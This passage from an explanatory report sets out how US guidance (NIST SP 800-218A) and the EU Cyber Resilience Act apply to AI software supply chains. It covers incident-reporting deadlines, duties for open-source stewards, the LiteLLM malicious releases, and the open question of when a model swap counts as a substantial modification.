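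The main US guidance is Special Publication 800-218A, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in July 2024. It adapts NIST's general framework for secure software development to generative AI. The publication recommends that anyone who acquires a model verify its integrity, provenance and security before use, and scan and test it for vulnerabilities and malicious content. The recommendations also cover adapters, datasets and configuration settings. NIST published a draft of version 1.2 of the general framework in December 2025, but it wrote the AI guidance for version 1.1.

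NIST's guidance is voluntary as well. Software suppliers used to have to give federal agencies a signed statement that they followed parts of the general framework. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew that rule and let each agency decide what to ask for.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is binding on businesses that supply hardware or software on the EU market, wherever they are based. It calls these businesses manufacturers. The company would be a manufacturer if it sold the chatbot software to other firms, but not if it built the chatbot only for its own employees. If it sold access only as an online service, a different EU law would probably apply.

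From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer must exercise due diligence (reasonable care) when it puts other people's components into a product, including free open-source ones. It must handle vulnerabilities in the whole product for a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. If it finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell the maintainer and share any fix it has developed. Receiving these fixes could help unpaid maintainers more than a donation would.

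Where technically feasible, manufacturers must also issue security updates separately from new features. That would ease the patching dilemma, since a customer could install the security fix at once and test the features later. Manufacturers must keep a bill of materials, but it only has to cover the product's direct dependencies, so LiteLLM could be missing if it was installed as a dependency of an agent framework.

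The Act's explanatory text suggests four ways to show due diligence, of which a manufacturer should use at least one:

- checking that the component carries the CE mark, the maker's declaration that it meets EU rules
- checking its history of security updates
- looking for it in public lists of vulnerabilities
- running additional security tests

Any of these may reveal a neglected component, but only the tests might have caught LiteLLM's October release. LiteLLM's developers released updates often, so it did not look neglected, and lists of vulnerabilities don't include malware that has just been published.

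Manufacturers that break the main rules face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* explains. Many do not seem ready for the law. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by the Linux Foundation and OpenSSF in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with it.

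### Reporting attacks within 24 hours

Since 11 September 2026, one part of the Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are using. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the deadlines. An early warning is due within 24 hours of learning of the event and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix is available, and the final report on an incident is due a month after the fuller notification.

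These duties also cover products that were already on the market. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, a law firm's guide, adds that they continue after the manufacturer stops supporting a product. Manufacturers do not have to search their old products for problems, but they must report any they learn of.

The October attack on LiteLLM came less than six weeks after the duties began. A malicious release is a severe incident under the Act because it can put malicious code on a user's systems. The company behind LiteLLM sells an enterprise version, so it probably counts as a manufacturer if it has EU customers. If it learned of the attack from the report at 12:06 UTC on 21 October, its early warning was due by 12:06 the next day and its fuller notification by 12:06 on 24 October.

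The early warning goes to a national response team and to ENISA, not to the public. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, who need to replace their passwords, but the Act does not say within how many hours. After the October release, the attacker was testing stolen keys within hours. The reports will probably be more useful for spotting campaigns that spread from project to project, such as TeamPCP's, than for warning users quickly.

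### How the Act treats open-source projects

Under the Act, a person who publishes free software and makes no money from it is not a manufacturer, so a volunteer who uploads a compressed copy of Qwen has no duties. Merely hosting the file does not make Hugging Face a distributor.

An organisation can be an "open-source software steward" if it provides long-term support for open-source software meant for use by businesses and plays a main role in keeping that software going. The Python Software Foundation is probably one. Stewards must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities in software they help to develop. The European Commission says they cannot be fined for breaking these rules.

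Sources differ on when stewards must start reporting. ENISA's factsheet describes their duties alongside those of manufacturers, and NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* states that "all entities" must report now. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) gives 11 December 2027 for stewards. That date seems right, because the early start covers only Article 14, which is about manufacturers, and the stewards' duty comes from Article 24.

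Lasse Collin would have been neither a manufacturer nor a steward, because he did not sell XZ and only an organisation can be a steward. The companies that included XZ in their products would have had to check it. This seems fair, since they earn money from it, but each might assume that another had looked. The Act allows the Commission to set up voluntary programmes in which anyone, including a group of manufacturers, could pay for a security assessment of an open-source project. Sharing the cost would make a thorough assessment more likely.

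### What remains unsettled

ETSI does not define a "major" update. Version numbers are a poor guide, because the attackers numbered LiteLLM's malicious March releases as small fixes. The size of a change is also a poor guide, since a few new lines in a system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour more than new weights do.

The Act's term "substantial modification" comes closest to a legal definition. A software update counts as one if it changes the product's intended purpose in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen, changes the nature of the hazard, or increases the cybersecurity risk. The manufacturer must then reassess the product. An ordinary security fix does not count. In *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomes the Commission's July 2026 guidance for making routine fixes less likely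 to bring heavy extra duties. The guidance is not binding, but the authorities will probably follow it, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

This definition is hard to apply to a new language model. Suppose a firm sells the chatbot and replaces its model with one that is more likely to follow instructions hidden in documents. The purpose is the same, but the risk has increased, so the change is substantial. The firm can discover this only by testing, so it has to test every new model to find out which ones the law requires it to reassess.

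It is also unclear whether a file of weights is software. BCLP quotes the Act's definition of software as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code", but weights are numbers. The question matters more for a publisher that sells weights alone than for a company that sells a product containing the model, because that product must be secure as a whole.

None of these texts sets a minimum depth for testing. An operator that asks a new model ten questions and one that asks 3,000 could both claim to have evaluated it, although ten answers without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%. It would be better to require each operator to write down the highest failure rate it can accept and then show that it ran enough tests to support that figure, because a fixed number of tests would not suit both a chatbot that recommends films and one that pays invoices.

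A customer can settle some of these points by contract. NCSC-NZ recommends including security requirements and agreeing who is responsible for what. A customer renting a model could also ask for fixed versions, a month's notice before the provider retires one, and a promise of a new version name whenever the weights, the system prompt or the software that runs the model changes. A small customer may not get these terms from a large provider. If it doesn't, it should run its regression tests on a schedule rather than wait for the provider to announce a change.
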